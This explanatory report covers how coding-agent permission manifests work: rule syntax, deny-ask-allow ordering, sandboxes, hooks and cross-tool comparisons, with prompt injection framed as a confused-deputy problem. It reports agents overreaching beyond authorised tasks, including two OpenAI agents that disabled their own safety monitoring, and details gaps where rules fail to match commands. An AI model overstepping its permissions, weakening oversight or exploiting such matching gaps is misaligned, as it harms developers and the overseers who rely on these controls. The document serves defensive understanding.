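# Permission manifests for coding agents: what they control, how they have failed and how people use them

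## What is a permission manifest, and what should it protect against?

A coding agent is a language model that works on software by calling tools such as a file editor, a web fetcher or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. A permission manifest is a file, or a set of fields within a file, that specifies in advance what an agent may do. A manifest might let the agent run a project's tests without asking, require the developer's approval before it sends anything to a live server, and forbid it to read a file of passwords.

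A model on its own only produces text. The harness, which is ordinary software around the model, turns this text into action. It receives the model's tool calls and decides whether to run them. It also reads the permission manifest, so a manifest can control only what passes through the harness.

### From a request to a tool call

Suppose a developer starts Claude Code in a project folder and types "fix the failing tests", an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The harness gives the model a long text containing the request, descriptions of the available tools, and any standing notes that the project keeps for agents. The model answers with a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its arguments. In this case it names the shell and the command that runs the test suite, but the command has not run yet.

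The harness now compares the call with its rules. An allow rule lets an action run without approval, an ask rule requires approval, and a deny rule blocks the action. If no rule settles whether the call can run, the outcome depends on the permission mode, a session-wide setting. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the developer sees the exact command and can accept it once, accept it and not be asked about it again, or refuse it. Recent versions start interactive sessions in a different mode, in which a reviewer model makes most of these decisions in place of the user.

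If the developer accepts, the harness runs the command as a normal process and returns its output to the model, which writes the next call. The model reads the errors, then searches for the relevant source files and opens them, mostly without a prompt, because Claude Code runs a built-in set of read-only commands without asking. It then proposes an edit, which needs approval again in Manual mode, and reruns the tests. If the developer chose "don't ask again" at the start, the tests now run without a prompt. According to the permissions page in Anthropic's documentation, the harness has saved that answer as a rule in a settings file, and the rule also applies to later sessions in the same repository. Some of a manifest's rules may therefore be answers that a developer gave in the middle of other work.

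The harness checks each tool call before it runs, using only the call itself. When that call runs a test suite, the tests can open files and network connections without any further tool calls, so the harness does not check those actions. Anyone who approves "run the tests" therefore approves whatever code the test files contain at that moment, including any lines the agent has just written.

That process normally runs with the developer's full access. According to Anthropic's guide, the agent can do anything the developer can do from the command line. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026), a paper on the security of these harnesses, describes the harness as a process that can open shells, rewrite directory trees and make network connections under the operator's identity. A working developer's account may well hold server keys, access tokens and the code of unrelated projects,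 and an agent repairing a test needs almost none of these. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding-agent systems, found that safety controls ranged from essentially none to several layers.

### Prompt injection and overreach

Prompt injection is text that steers an agent towards actions its user did not ask for. It can sit in anything the agent reads, such as a source file, a bug report, a web page or a tool description. It works because the model receives the developer's request and everything the agent reads as one body of text, and nothing reliably marks which parts carry authority. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, list this mixing of instructions and data as one reason permissions are harder to get right for agents than for earlier software. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating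 Systems*, examined four general-purpose, OpenClaw-style assistants that run on a user's own machine and handle mail, calendars and files. All four put trusted and untrusted data into a single context. The study excludes coding agents on the grounds that their environment is more tightly controlled, but Claude Code's context also holds file contents and command output next to the user's messages.

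*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a way round authorisation, in which untrusted content uses the authority of the human user. This view is more useful for judging a manifest because it assumes that some injected text will steer the model, and focuses on what the model can then do.

Overreach is when an agent does more than the user's task authorised, and it can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's engineers, who call it "overeager behavior", list it as one of four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action. The agent has the goal right but goes further than the user would approve, for example, by using a credential it happened to find or deleting something that seemed to be in the way. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026), a study of this behaviour on harmless tasks, treats the risk as a matter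 of authorisation rather than capability, since the agent can finish the job and still do damage. Users rarely list what is off limits, so the agent has to infer it. In October 2026, OpenAI said that two agents had taken routine coding instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

The overeager study covered 500 scenarios, four agent products and six models in roughly 7,500 runs, according to a review of the field, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026). On Claude Code, the rate of unrequested actions was 0.0% when the prompt stated what the task authorised and 17.1% when the researchers removed that statement. The review suggests that the agent was relying on the statement rather than inferring the limits from the task. A later benchmark, *SNARE* (2026),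 found overreach on 19.51% of harmless tasks across four agents and five models. *SNARE* uses scenarios designed to provoke overreach by offering tempting shortcuts, so this figure does not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary work.

When a deny rule forbids a command, the harness blocks it whether it resulted from a hostile web page or from the model overreaching on its own, so nobody has to detect the injection first. However, the harness also allows any permitted command, even a harmful one. An agent that may edit files and use version control can rewrite the wrong file or discard the wrong branch without breaking a rule.

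### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) sets out eight design principles for protection mechanisms, four of which are relevant to judging permission manifests.

The best-known principle is least privilege, which says that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly by the damage that accidents and errors can do, so it covers overreach as well as attacks. It is harder to apply to a coding agent than to a compiler, which does the same job every day, because an agent's job changes with each request. Even within one request, the agent may need read access one minute and network access the next. A team that writes a single manifest for all its tasks will almost inevitably grant more access than any one task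 needs.

Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, a system denies access by default and grants it only under stated conditions. If a list of permitted actions leaves something out, somebody soon notices because the system refuses a legitimate request, whereas a gap in a list of forbidden actions lets the action through and may stay hidden until somebody misuses it. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* argues that coding agents routinely invert this default, since they inherit the developer's files, credentials and network access as soon as they are installed. That is a fair description of the agent's process, but it applies less well to a harness in a mode like Claude Code's Manual mode, which asks before running most commands that no rule covers. It does not ask again about what an approved command does while running.

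Under complete mediation, the system checks every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder added that designers should be sceptical of schemes that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A "don't ask again" option is such a scheme. Surapani and colleagues apply the principle to agents by calling for an authorisation decision at each tool call instead of one broad credential at the start of a session. This is an improvement, but it can still leave individual accesses unchecked, because one tool call can start a script that touches thousands of files.

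Psychological acceptability means that the people who write the rules should be able to apply the protection correctly and routinely. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that people will make errors if they have to translate what they want into a very different language.

*The Confused Deputy* (1988) recounts a story that Hardy, who wrote the paper, called nearly true. At Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, a compiler had special permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify to the system whose authority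 it was using for which purpose.

A coding agent under prompt injection is in much the same position. It holds the developer's authority and acts on instructions from someone who has none. The problem is worse in one respect, because directions from the user and from any file the agent opens reach the model in the same form. Hardy's compiler also acted for two parties, but through separate channels, a built-in file name and a user's parameter, and a programmer could at least see which was which.

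Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would have held one token for the statistics file, and the user would have given it another for the debugging output. A user with no token for the billing file could not have passed one on. Permission manifests for coding agents instead match names and text patterns. Hardy had found that, with rules like these, each new clause that let programs open files made some previously secure program insecure, and each new restriction broke a legitimate one. The last time he wrote the conditions down, they needed fourteen logical operators.

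### Instructions, rules and operating-system limits

A developer who wants to restrict an agent, for example by keeping it away from a file of production passwords, can express this in three places, with very different results.

The developer can write it as a sentence in CLAUDE.md, the file of standing notes that Claude Code gives to the model, or in AGENTS.md, its counterpart for other coding agents. This is an instruction, which the model will usually follow but nothing else on the machine enforces. Anthropic's documentation says that such text shapes what Claude tries to do but does not change what Claude Code allows. Pirch and colleagues make the same point about the Markdown files of OpenClaw-style assistants, where later text can override any security guidance.

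The developer can instead write a deny rule for the file's path. The harness then refuses any call that matches the rule's pattern, whatever the model has concluded. However, Anthropic warns that a rule on shell commands covers the form the model usually writes and is not a security boundary around the program.

Or the developer can use a sandbox, a set of limits on files and network that the operating system enforces on a process and its children. If those limits block the password file, a process in the sandbox cannot open it, however the command was worded and whether or not the harness parsed it correctly.

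*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) measured how often written security instructions could have been enforced by Claude Code's built-in controls. Yan collected 481 public CLAUDE.md files and picked out 4,661 lines and sentences containing words such as "must" or "never". A language model classed 870 of them as security rules and judged whether a built-in control could apply each one without extra code. Two security practitioners independently labelled a sample of 180. When a control had to cover the whole rule, 4.4% had a match. The model's own, looser count gave 16.6%. A deny rule can enforce "Do not run rails credentials" by blocking that command, but no permission pattern can enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because none inspects what a commit contains. Developers can't tell from a rule's wording alone whether a built-in control could enforce it.

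Yan checked whether a matching control exists, but not whether a project had switched it on or enforced the rule by other means, such as automated checks on the code. Most of the files came from young and obscure repositories, and the word search missed about a third of the security rules. Many of the rules depend on a condition that a pattern cannot express, such as publishing a package only when a release is due, so the gap is not simply due to developers' carelessness. It also reflects the translation problem that Saltzer and Schroeder described, since the permission language often cannot express what the developer means.

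### The kinds of manifest

Several kinds of file count as permission manifests. The descriptions below follow Claude Code; other tools have their own versions.

| Kind | What it contains | Usual author |
|---|---|---|
| Settings file | Allow, ask and deny rules; the permission mode | The developer or the team |
| Skill frontmatter | The header of a skill file (SKILL.md, instructions for one kind of task), which can list tools | The skill's author, often a stranger |
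| Agent definition | The tools open to a subagent, a helper that takes on part of a task | The developer, the team or a plugin's author |
| MCP configuration | The MCP servers to connect to, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol | The developer or the team |
| Organisation policy | Managed settings, which users and projects cannot override | An administrator |

Settings can be spread across several files. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) distinguishes a project file shared by the whole team, a personal file for the same project that stays out of version control, and a file that covers everything the user does on that machine. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that teammates, or whoever sent the project, can write the project's rules, and that the layers can conflict. Some manifests also expand what the agent can do, as when an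 entry in an MCP configuration gives it new tools.

An Android app or a browser extension comes with a manifest that lists the permissions it requests, and the system refuses anything not listed, so an app that never requested the camera cannot use it. Manifests for coding agents also list permissions, but an action that no rule mentions leads to a prompt or a reviewer model more often than to a refusal. An allow rule for a shell command typically just removes a prompt, since the developer's account could already run the command. The author of a phone app also knows what the app's code will do, whereas a coding agent chooses its actions as it runs. Some of the research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed borrow the choices familiar from phones ("always", "once", "never"). They also share a known weakness of that design: people who face too many prompts often grant more than they should.

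## How does a tool decide whether an action matches a rule?

Claude Code decides whether a rule applies by comparing the model's tool call with a pattern written earlier. It is a useful example because Anthropic documents the procedure in unusual detail. The details here are from November and early December 2026, and they change often.

### The form of a rule

A rule takes the form `Tool` or `Tool(specifier)`. The tools include `Bash` (the shell), `Read`, `Edit` and `WebFetch`. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, `Bash(npm run build)` matches only that exact command, `Read(./.env)` matches reading the `.env` file in the current directory, and `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` matches web requests to example.com. `Bash` on its own matches every shell command.

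Rules must use the tool's internal name, which can differ from the label on the screen. For example, the tool labeled "Stop Task" is named `TaskStop`, so a rule for "Stop Task" matches nothing. Claude Code warns at startup if a deny or ask rule contains this mistake.

A deny rule without a specifier removes the whole tool from the model's context. A deny rule with a specifier leaves the tool in context and blocks matching calls when the model attempts them. Removing the tool is more robust if a team can do without it, because the harness then has no command text to interpret.

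Deny and ask rules can also match one of a call's input parameters. For example, `Agent(model:opus)` matches requests to start a helper on the Opus model. Allow rules cannot do this, because one acceptable value does not make the whole call safe. In many other cases too, Claude Code interprets rules that withhold access more broadly than rules that grant it.

### Deny, then ask, then allow

Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules. The first match decides the outcome, even if a later rule is more specific. For example, if a settings file denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command of Amazon's cloud tool, and allows `Bash(aws s3 ls)`, which only lists stored files, Claude Code blocks the listing command because the deny rule matches first. Similarly, a broad ask rule causes a prompt even when a narrower allow rule also matches.

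A team can therefore make exceptions to a broad allow rule but not to a broad deny rule. To let only the listing command run freely, a team has to leave out the broad deny rule, allow that one command, and rely on the permission mode to stop the others.

This is inconvenient, but it makes a deny rule easy to reason about. If `Bash(aws *)` is in a deny list, no allow rule can weaken it, not even one that a developer saved by choosing "don't ask again". A deny rule in one settings file also overrides an allow rule in any other.

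File rules offer a limited way around this. In a deny list, a pattern that starts with an exclamation mark cancels part of an earlier pattern, so `Read(*.env)` followed by `Read(!sample.env)` blocks every file whose name ends in `.env` except `sample.env`. The exception applies only to rules from the same source, and it cannot unblock a file inside a folder that another rule blocks entirely.

Rules are only part of the sequence. In its guide for developers who build on the same software, Anthropic sets out six steps:

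1. Hooks, which are programs supplied by the user, can block the call.
2. Deny rules can block it.
3. Ask rules can send it for approval.
4. The permission mode can settle it.
5. Allow rules can approve it.
6. If the call is still undecided, the question goes to the user or to the application running the agent.

Claude Code checks the permission mode before the allow rules. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it approves almost everything at the fourth step. If a developer selects that mode and lists only `Read` as an allowed tool, the agent can still run commands and edit files. The only remaining limits are deny rules, ask rules, hooks and a short list of actions that no mode approves automatically.

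### When no rule matches

If no rule mentions an action, the outcome depends on the permission mode. The table, based on Anthropic's description of the modes, shows what happens to a shell command.

| Permission mode | Outcome for a shell command that no rule covers |
|---|---|
| Manual (`default`) | Claude Code asks the user |
| `acceptEdits` | Claude Code runs a few file commands, such as `mkdir` and `mv`, inside the working directory and asks about the rest |
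| `plan` | A reviewer model decides if one is available; otherwise Claude Code asks |
| `auto` | A reviewer model decides |
| `dontAsk` | Claude Code refuses |
| `bypassPermissions` | The command runs, with a few exceptions |

Claude Code now starts interactive sessions in `auto` unless a setting specifies another mode. It starts scripted runs in Manual mode and, because nobody is there to give approval, refuses any call that needs it. With the same settings file, it can therefore send a command to a reviewer model when a developer is at the terminal but block that command in an overnight job.

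Some actions need no rule. The built-in read-only commands, including `ls`, `cat`, `grep` and the read-only forms of `git`, normally run without a prompt in every mode. Users cannot edit this set, but they can add an ask or deny rule for any command in it. Reading files inside the working directory, the folder where the session started, needs no approval either.

At the other extreme, no allow rule in a settings file can approve certain actions in advance. One is writing to protected paths, such as `.git`, shell startup files and `.claude`, the folder that holds the agent's own settings. Without that protection, a rule that let the agent edit anything in the project would also let it rewrite its own permissions. Another is deleting critical directories, such as the user's home directory, although Anthropic warns that its check can miss some such deletions.

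### Shell commands

An asterisk in a shell rule stands for any text, including spaces. `Bash(git log *)` covers `git log` with any options, while `Bash(git *)` covers every `git` command. A rule with no asterisk matches one exact command. A space before the asterisk also matters. `Bash(ls *)` matches `ls -la` but not `lsof`, a different program, whereas `Bash(ls*)` matches both.

The position of the asterisk can change what a rule permits. In May 2026, the sample settings in Anthropic's documentation included `Bash(git * main)` as an allow rule. The asterisk takes the place of the subcommand, the word that determines what git does, so the rule permits any git command that ends in "main", including some that start another program, even though it looks like a rule about a branch called "main". By November, Claude Code was printing a warning about allow rules of this form. Since the vendor's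 own example had this problem, ordinary users will probably make the same mistake.

Models often join several commands on one line. Claude Code splits the line at the shell's separators and compares each part with the rules. It runs the line without a prompt only if every part matches an allow rule or belongs to the read-only set. It blocks the line if any part matches a deny rule and prompts the user if any part matches an ask rule, even if that part is inside a loop or another command. If the user approves `git status && npm test` and chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code saves a rule only for `npm test`, because `git status` doesn't need one.

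A wrapper is a program used to run another program, such as `timeout`, which stops a command after a set period. Claude Code removes a fixed list of wrappers before matching, so `Bash(npm test *)` also covers `timeout 30 npm test`. The list leaves out tools that run commands inside a development environment, such as `npx` and `docker exec`, and users cannot extend it. An allow rule with an asterisk after one of those tools, such as `Bash(npx *)`, would approve any command run through it. Anthropic advises writing a separate rule for each inner command instead.

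A command can also begin by setting an environment variable, a named value that programs read when they start. An allow rule still matches if the variable is on a list of known-safe variables, while a deny or ask rule matches no matter which variable is set.

If a command sends its output to a file, Claude Code checks that file against the rules for editing, so approval for the command does not cover writing to the file. If Claude Code cannot fully parse a command in Manual mode, it asks for approval rather than assuming that the command is read-only. It also asks for approval of any command longer than 10,000 characters, for the same reason.

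### File paths

Rules for `Read` and `Edit` use the pattern syntax of gitignore files, which list the files git should ignore. The start of a pattern determines its anchor, the directory where matching begins.

| Pattern starts with | Anchor | Example |
|---|---|---|
| `//` | The root of the file system | `Read(//Users/alice/secrets/**)` |
| `~/` | The user's home directory | `Read(~/Documents/*.pdf)` |
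| `/` | A directory that depends on which settings file holds the rule | `Edit(/src/**)` |
| `./` or a plain name | The current directory | `Read(*.env)` |

A single leading slash is easy to misread in a Claude Code rule. On most systems, a path such as `/Users/alice/file` starts at the root, but in a rule the starting point depends on which settings file contains it. In a project's settings file, `Read(/secrets/**)` refers to the project's own `secrets` folder. In a user's personal settings, the same line refers to a `secrets` folder inside Claude Code's configuration directory, so a deny rule placed there leaves the project's secrets uncovered. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about translating intentions into an unfamiliar language applies here.

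In a pattern, one asterisk matches within a single folder and two match across folders. A plain file name matches at any depth, so `Read(.env)` covers every `.env` file in or under the current directory, but not one in the folder above. A deny rule that names a single folder also matches at any depth, so `Read(secrets/**)` covers every folder called `secrets` below the current directory. An allow rule such as `Edit(src/**)` covers only the `src` folder directly inside the current directory.

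For a symbolic link, which is a file that points to another file or folder, Claude Code checks both the path the model requested and the file or folder it leads to. An allow rule applies only if both match, and a deny rule applies if either does. Suppose a developer allows reading in `./project` and denies reading in `~/.ssh`, where login keys are usually kept. If `./project/key` is a link to one of those keys, Claude Code blocks the read. When the tool opens a file that passed the check, it confirms that the path still leads to the same place, in case the link has changed since.

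In Claude Code, `Edit` rules govern all the built-in editing tools. According to Anthropic's tools reference, a deny rule for `Read` also stops the main editing tools from changing the file, and an allow rule for `Edit` also permits reading it. Claude Code accepts a rule such as `Write(docs/**)`, but it has no effect on writes. Controlling writes to those files requires `Edit(docs/**)`.

File rules also apply to shell commands, such as `cat`, that Claude Code recognises as reading or writing a named file, but not to scripts that open files themselves.

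### Web domains, MCP tools and subagents

Web rules match the host name in the requested address. `WebFetch(domain:example.com)` covers only that host, and subdomains need a separate rule, `WebFetch(domain:*.example.com)`. An asterisk at the end of a name does not match a dot, so `WebFetch(domain:example.*)` matches `example.org` but not `example.evil.com`, which an attacker could register. These rules apply only to the fetch tool, so an agent that is also allowed to run network programs in the shell can reach other sites that way.

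A rule for an MCP tool contains the server's name and usually the tool's name, as in `mcp__puppeteer__puppeteer_navigate`, where Puppeteer is a browser-control server. `mcp__puppeteer__*` covers all of that server's tools. A deny rule can use `mcp__*` to block every MCP tool, but Claude Code ignores the same pattern in an allow rule, which must name a specific server.

In settings files, Claude Code skips any MCP rule that contains parentheses, so a rule there cannot restrict an MCP tool's arguments. For instance, a rule can let the agent use a database tool but cannot limit it to one table. MCP rules can therefore only roughly enforce least privilege, unless the server's author has divided the work into narrow tools.

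A subagent rule names the subagent, as in `Agent(Explore)`. Starting a subagent does not cause a prompt, but Claude Code checks each of the subagent's tool calls against the same permission rules. Denying a subagent prevents the main agent from using it but does not change the main agent's own access. A developer can limit what a subagent can access by shortening the tool list in its definition or writing deny rules for specific actions.

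### Hooks

A hook is a program or other check that the user supplies and Claude Code runs at set points in a session. The PreToolUse hook, which matters most for permissions, runs before a tool call. It receives the tool's name and arguments as structured text, and it can approve the call, block it, make Claude Code ask the user, or leave the decision to the rules.

Anthropic's hooks reference gives an example of how to stop the agent from deleting whole folders. The settings file makes Claude Code run a script whenever a shell command uses the deletion program `rm`. If the script finds the option that deletes folders and their contents without confirmation, it returns a refusal, and the model receives the reason. If the command deletes a single file, the script returns no decision and the normal rules apply.

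A hook's refusal overrides an allow rule, but its approval does not override a deny or ask rule. Teams can therefore also write an "everything except" rule by allowing all shell commands and having a hook reject particular ones. A hook can also check conditions that no pattern can express, such as those Yan found in many written security rules.

Hooks are not fail-safe by default. If a hook's script crashes, takes too long, or is missing because of a mistyped path, Claude Code carries on as though the hook had made no decision. A script has to return exit code 2 to block a call, because exit code 1, which programs conventionally use to report failure, normally lets the call continue. Since version 2.1.295, users can set `onFailure` to `"block"` so that a failed hook stops the call.

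Anthropic recommends hooks for inspecting commands that permission rules might miss, but tells users to rely on the rules, not hooks, for hard limits. The second recommendation concerns the filter that decides when a hook runs, which Anthropic calls "best-effort". A hook avoids this problem if it runs on every shell command and blocks the command when the hook itself fails. But if its script only searches for certain words, it can miss commands much as a rule can.

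Plugins can add mods, which are code that runs inside Claude Code itself. Deny rules take precedence over allow rules and ordinary hooks, but a mod can approve a call that a deny rule refuses if the machine has no managed settings and the session is not using a Team or Enterprise login.

### A worked example

The following settings file is in the `.claude` folder of a small JavaScript project, and the developer has already agreed to let the project's configuration take effect. `npm run` starts a script defined in the project's `package.json` file, and `git push` sends saved changes to a server.

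```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "defaultMode": "default",
    "allow": ["Bash(npm run *)", "Edit(/src/**)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(git push *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(npm run deploy *)", "Read(.env)"]
  }
}
```

The `defaultMode` line selects Manual mode for sessions in the terminal. The table applies the file to eight ordinary actions in such a session.

| Action | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Run `npm run build` | Runs | `Bash(npm run *)` allows it |
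| Run `npm run deploy` | Blocked | `Bash(npm run deploy *)` denies it, and Claude Code checks deny rules before allow rules |
| Run `npm install` | Asks | No rule matches, and the command is not in the read-only set |
| Run `git status` | Runs | No rule matches, but the command is in the read-only set |
| Run `npm run build && git push` | Asks | Claude Code splits the line, and `Bash(git push *)` matches one part |
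| Edit `src/app.js` | Runs | `Edit(/src/**)` allows it |
| Edit `README.md` | Asks | The file is outside `src`, and Manual mode asks about edits |
| Read `config/.env` | Blocked | `Read(.env)` matches that file name at any depth |

Changing the mode changes several of these outcomes, even if the rules stay the same. In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses all three actions that led to a prompt. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it allows `npm install` and the edit to `README.md`, but the line containing `git push` still needs approval. In `auto` mode, it allows the `README.md` edit, and a reviewer model judges `npm install`. The reviewer also judges `npm run build`, because Claude Code suspends `Bash(npm run *)` in this mode, treating such rules as permission to run arbitrary code. The deny rules block the same two actions in every mode.

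Each allow rule in the file looks modest, but together they let the agent edit anything in `src` and then start a project script that executes the new code, without a permission prompt.

### Why command text is hard to match

The harness can check only the text of a command, but the command's effect depends on what the shell, the program and the surrounding environment do with that text. The shell causes some of the difficulty because it rewrites a command before the program starts, filling in variables and replacing wildcards with the names of matching files. A file name can look like an option, so a search that seems harmless might delete files. In Manual mode, Claude Code therefore asks before running `find` or `git` with an unquoted wildcard, but it doesn't ask for simpler commands such as `ls`.

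A program may do more than its command shows. Git, for example, can run scripts that belong to a repository, so even a command that only looks up information may start other code in an unfamiliar folder. Claude Code therefore asks for approval when a line changes to a different directory and then runs git. It also asks when a command changes `PATH`, the environment variable that determines which program a name refers to, even if the rest of the command only reads.

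Anthropic has handled many such cases one at a time. Claude Code version 2.1.257 began checking the files that a command takes as input. Version 2.1.268 began applying deny rules written with a linked folder's path to the folder's real location, and version 2.1.269 began checking the files written by the `tee` utility. Before each release, some rules covered less than the people who wrote them might have assumed. The list of fixes keeps growing, much as Hardy's access conditions did.

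It also means a settings file can change meaning without anyone editing it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* found that Anthropic had added 41 pages to its documentation and removed 29 between late August and mid-November 2026. Teams that rely on a particular rule would benefit from retesting it after an update.

If an allow rule fails to match a harmless command, the user usually sees an unnecessary prompt. If a deny rule fails to match a harmful one, the outcome depends on the remaining rules and the permission mode. In Manual mode with few allow rules, the user probably sees a prompt and can still refuse. With a broad allow rule or in `bypassPermissions` mode, the command may run without a prompt. Deny rules for shell commands are therefore least dependable as exceptions to a broad permission, which is where people may feel they need them most. The rule against `npm run deploy`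 in the worked example is one of these exceptions.

This is why Anthropic warns that a deny or ask rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the program can be started in other ways. Anthropic also says that patterns that try to restrict a command's arguments are fragile. Its example is a rule meant to limit the download program `curl` to GitHub addresses, which fails to match several ordinary ways of making the same request. A server can also redirect the request to a different address after the harness has checked it.

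To restrict web access, Anthropic suggests denying `curl` and similar programs in the shell and allowing chosen domains through `WebFetch`. It adds that enforcing the restriction reliably also requires a sandbox with its own list of permitted hosts. A hook that inspects the full command is another option.

The sandbox is its main recommendation for limits on files and networks that should not depend on how a command is worded. Claude Code adds the paths and domains in its permission rules to the sandbox's configuration, so when the sandbox is on, a deny rule for reading a password file can also stop a script that tries to open the file directly. The sandbox does not cover the built-in `Read` tool, as noted in guidance from the University of Vermont, so the permission rule is still needed to block that tool.

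## How do the main coding tools and agent frameworks differ?

Most coding tools let a user allow some actions in advance, require approval for others and block the rest, but similar rules can have very different effects in different tools. In Claude Code, an allow rule for a shell command mainly removes the approval prompt. In OpenAI's Codex, it also lets the command run outside the sandbox, so a rule copied from Claude Code to Codex can grant much more access than its author intended.

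The table compares these two tools with GitHub Copilot, which works in Microsoft's editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) and on the command line (Copilot CLI). The Codex entries follow OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, *Rules* and *Permissions*. The Copilot entries follow Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions*, related pages and documentation from GitHub. Vendors change their defaults often, so each column has a date.

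| | Claude Code (November–December 2026) | Codex (August–November 2026) | GitHub Copilot (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can a rule name? | A tool, alone or with a command pattern, path or domain | The first words of a command, a path, a domain or an MCP tool | A tool, a command or its first words, or a web domain |
| What happens if no rule applies? | The permission mode decides; interactive sessions start with a reviewer model | Commands run in a sandbox; the agent needs approval to leave it | VS Code follows the session's permission level; Copilot CLI asks before potentially destructive actions |
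| Which rule wins? | Deny, then ask, then allow | The strictest for commands, the most specific for paths, deny for domains | In Copilot CLI, deny rules override saved approvals; in VS Code, the sandbox still limits approved commands |
| How far does a saved approval reach? | Later sessions in the same repository | All of the user's projects | VS Code offers a session, a workspace or all sessions; Copilot CLI saves most approvals by location but web domains for all sessions |
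| Does the operating system back the rules? | Yes, if the sandbox is on | Yes, by default | VS Code has a sandbox for terminal commands |

### Prompts and sandboxes

Codex relies on its sandbox first and on approval second. For a folder under version control, OpenAI recommends letting the agent read files, edit them and run commands in the workspace without asking. The operating system stops those commands from writing outside the workspace or using the network. For other folders, OpenAI recommends read-only access. In either case, the agent has to ask before it goes beyond these limits, for example to edit a file in another folder or download a package.

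A test suite therefore runs without a prompt in Codex's recommended setting, as it would after a saved approval in Claude Code. If the tests try to change a file in the developer's home directory, Codex's sandbox blocks the change, but Claude Code blocks it only if its own sandbox is on.

OpenAI's *示例配置*, the Chinese edition of its sample configuration, says Codex's default approval policy, `on-request`, lets the model decide when to ask. The sandbox reduces the risk, because an action that crosses its limits fails if the model doesn't ask first. But a developer can turn the sandbox off and keep `on-request`. Crosley's *Codex untrusted Approval Policy Retired* (2026) points out that OpenAI gives two examples of when Codex asks, leaving the sandbox and using the network, and that neither applies when the sandbox is off.

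Codex's command rules control what can run outside the sandbox. Each rule lists the first words of a command and gives one of three decisions: `allow`, `prompt` or `forbidden`. With `allow`, the command runs outside the sandbox without a prompt. A rule that allows `npm run` would therefore let every project script run outside the sandbox, including scripts that run code the agent has just written. Those scripts could already run inside the sandbox without a prompt, so a developer who adds the rule for convenience might mostly increase risk.

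VS Code separates approval from sandboxing more clearly than Codex does. Microsoft says the VS Code sandbox limits which files and network resources a terminal command can reach, even after the user approves the command. When the sandbox is on, a careless approval in VS Code does less damage than a careless `allow` rule in Codex.

Cursor, another code editor with a built-in agent, adopted a design closer to Codex's in version 2.0, released in October 2025. On macOS, it began running shell commands in a sandbox by default unless they were on the user's allowlist. Adding a command to that list therefore let it run outside the sandbox as well as without a prompt.

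A sandbox does not hide everything a developer might want to protect. By default, Codex passes all of the developer's environment variables to the commands it runs. OpenAI's sample configuration includes an optional filter for variables whose names contain KEY, SECRET or TOKEN, but the filter is off by default. With the network off, a command has fewer ways to send these values elsewhere, but it can still read them.

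### How the tools read commands

Claude Code matches a command against a text pattern, whereas Codex compares the command's separate words with those in the rule. OpenAI's example is a rule for `gh pr view`, which displays a proposed code change on GitHub. The rule matches commands that start with those three words, but not commands with an option between `pr` and `view`. As in Claude Code, a missed match does more harm in a rule that blocks a command than in one that allows it.

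Codex also splits a plain chain of commands and checks each one, but if the line includes features such as variables, wildcards or loops, it treats the whole line as one call to the shell. OpenAI describes this as conservative, which is true for allow rules, because permission for one harmless command can't approve the rest of the line. But a `forbidden` rule for a command inside the line can't match either, so protection then depends on the sandbox and the approval policy. Claude Code does look for denied commands inside loops.

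Zed, an open-source editor with its own agent, uses regular expressions, a more general pattern language. Its 2026 documentation recommends marking word boundaries so that a pattern for `rm` doesn't match longer words containing those letters. Zed parses chained commands in more than a dozen shells, including PowerShell and Nushell. This helps teams that work on different systems, but whoever writes the rules needs to know regular expressions.

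Codex lets authors test their rules. A rule can include examples of commands that should and should not match, which Codex checks when it loads the file. A separate command, `codex execpolicy check`, reports the decision for a given command and the rules that produced it. These tests can catch a misplaced word before anyone relies on the rule, although they cover only the cases the author thought of.

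### Which rule wins

Codex resolves conflicts differently for commands, domains and file paths. If several command rules match, the most restrictive decision applies. For domains, `deny` always overrides `allow`. For file paths, the more specific entry applies, and `deny` has priority only when two entries are equally specific.

Codex's path rules belong to permission profiles, a beta feature that combines file and network limits under one name. OpenAI shows a profile that denies access to `~/Documents` but allows writing in `~/Documents/codex`. This makes it easier to grant access to one project and nothing around it, but a reader who sees a folder marked `deny` has to check whether a narrower entry reopens part of it. Claude Code's exceptions can't reopen part of a denied folder.

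Other tools apply their rules in different orders. In Zed, deny patterns and built-in security rules apply even if the user approves all tools by default. Patterns that require confirmation take priority over patterns that allow an action, and if no pattern matches, Zed uses the tool's default and then the global one. Gemini CLI's policy files, which Google introduced in late 2025, give each rule a priority number, and the matching rule with the highest number wins. In early 2026, the open-source agent OpenCode applied the last matching rule in its configuration, so moving a rule could change its effect. It also allowed most actions by default.

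Ordering rules by priority or position gives their author more freedom than Claude Code's deny-first order, but the reader has to know every rule that might match.

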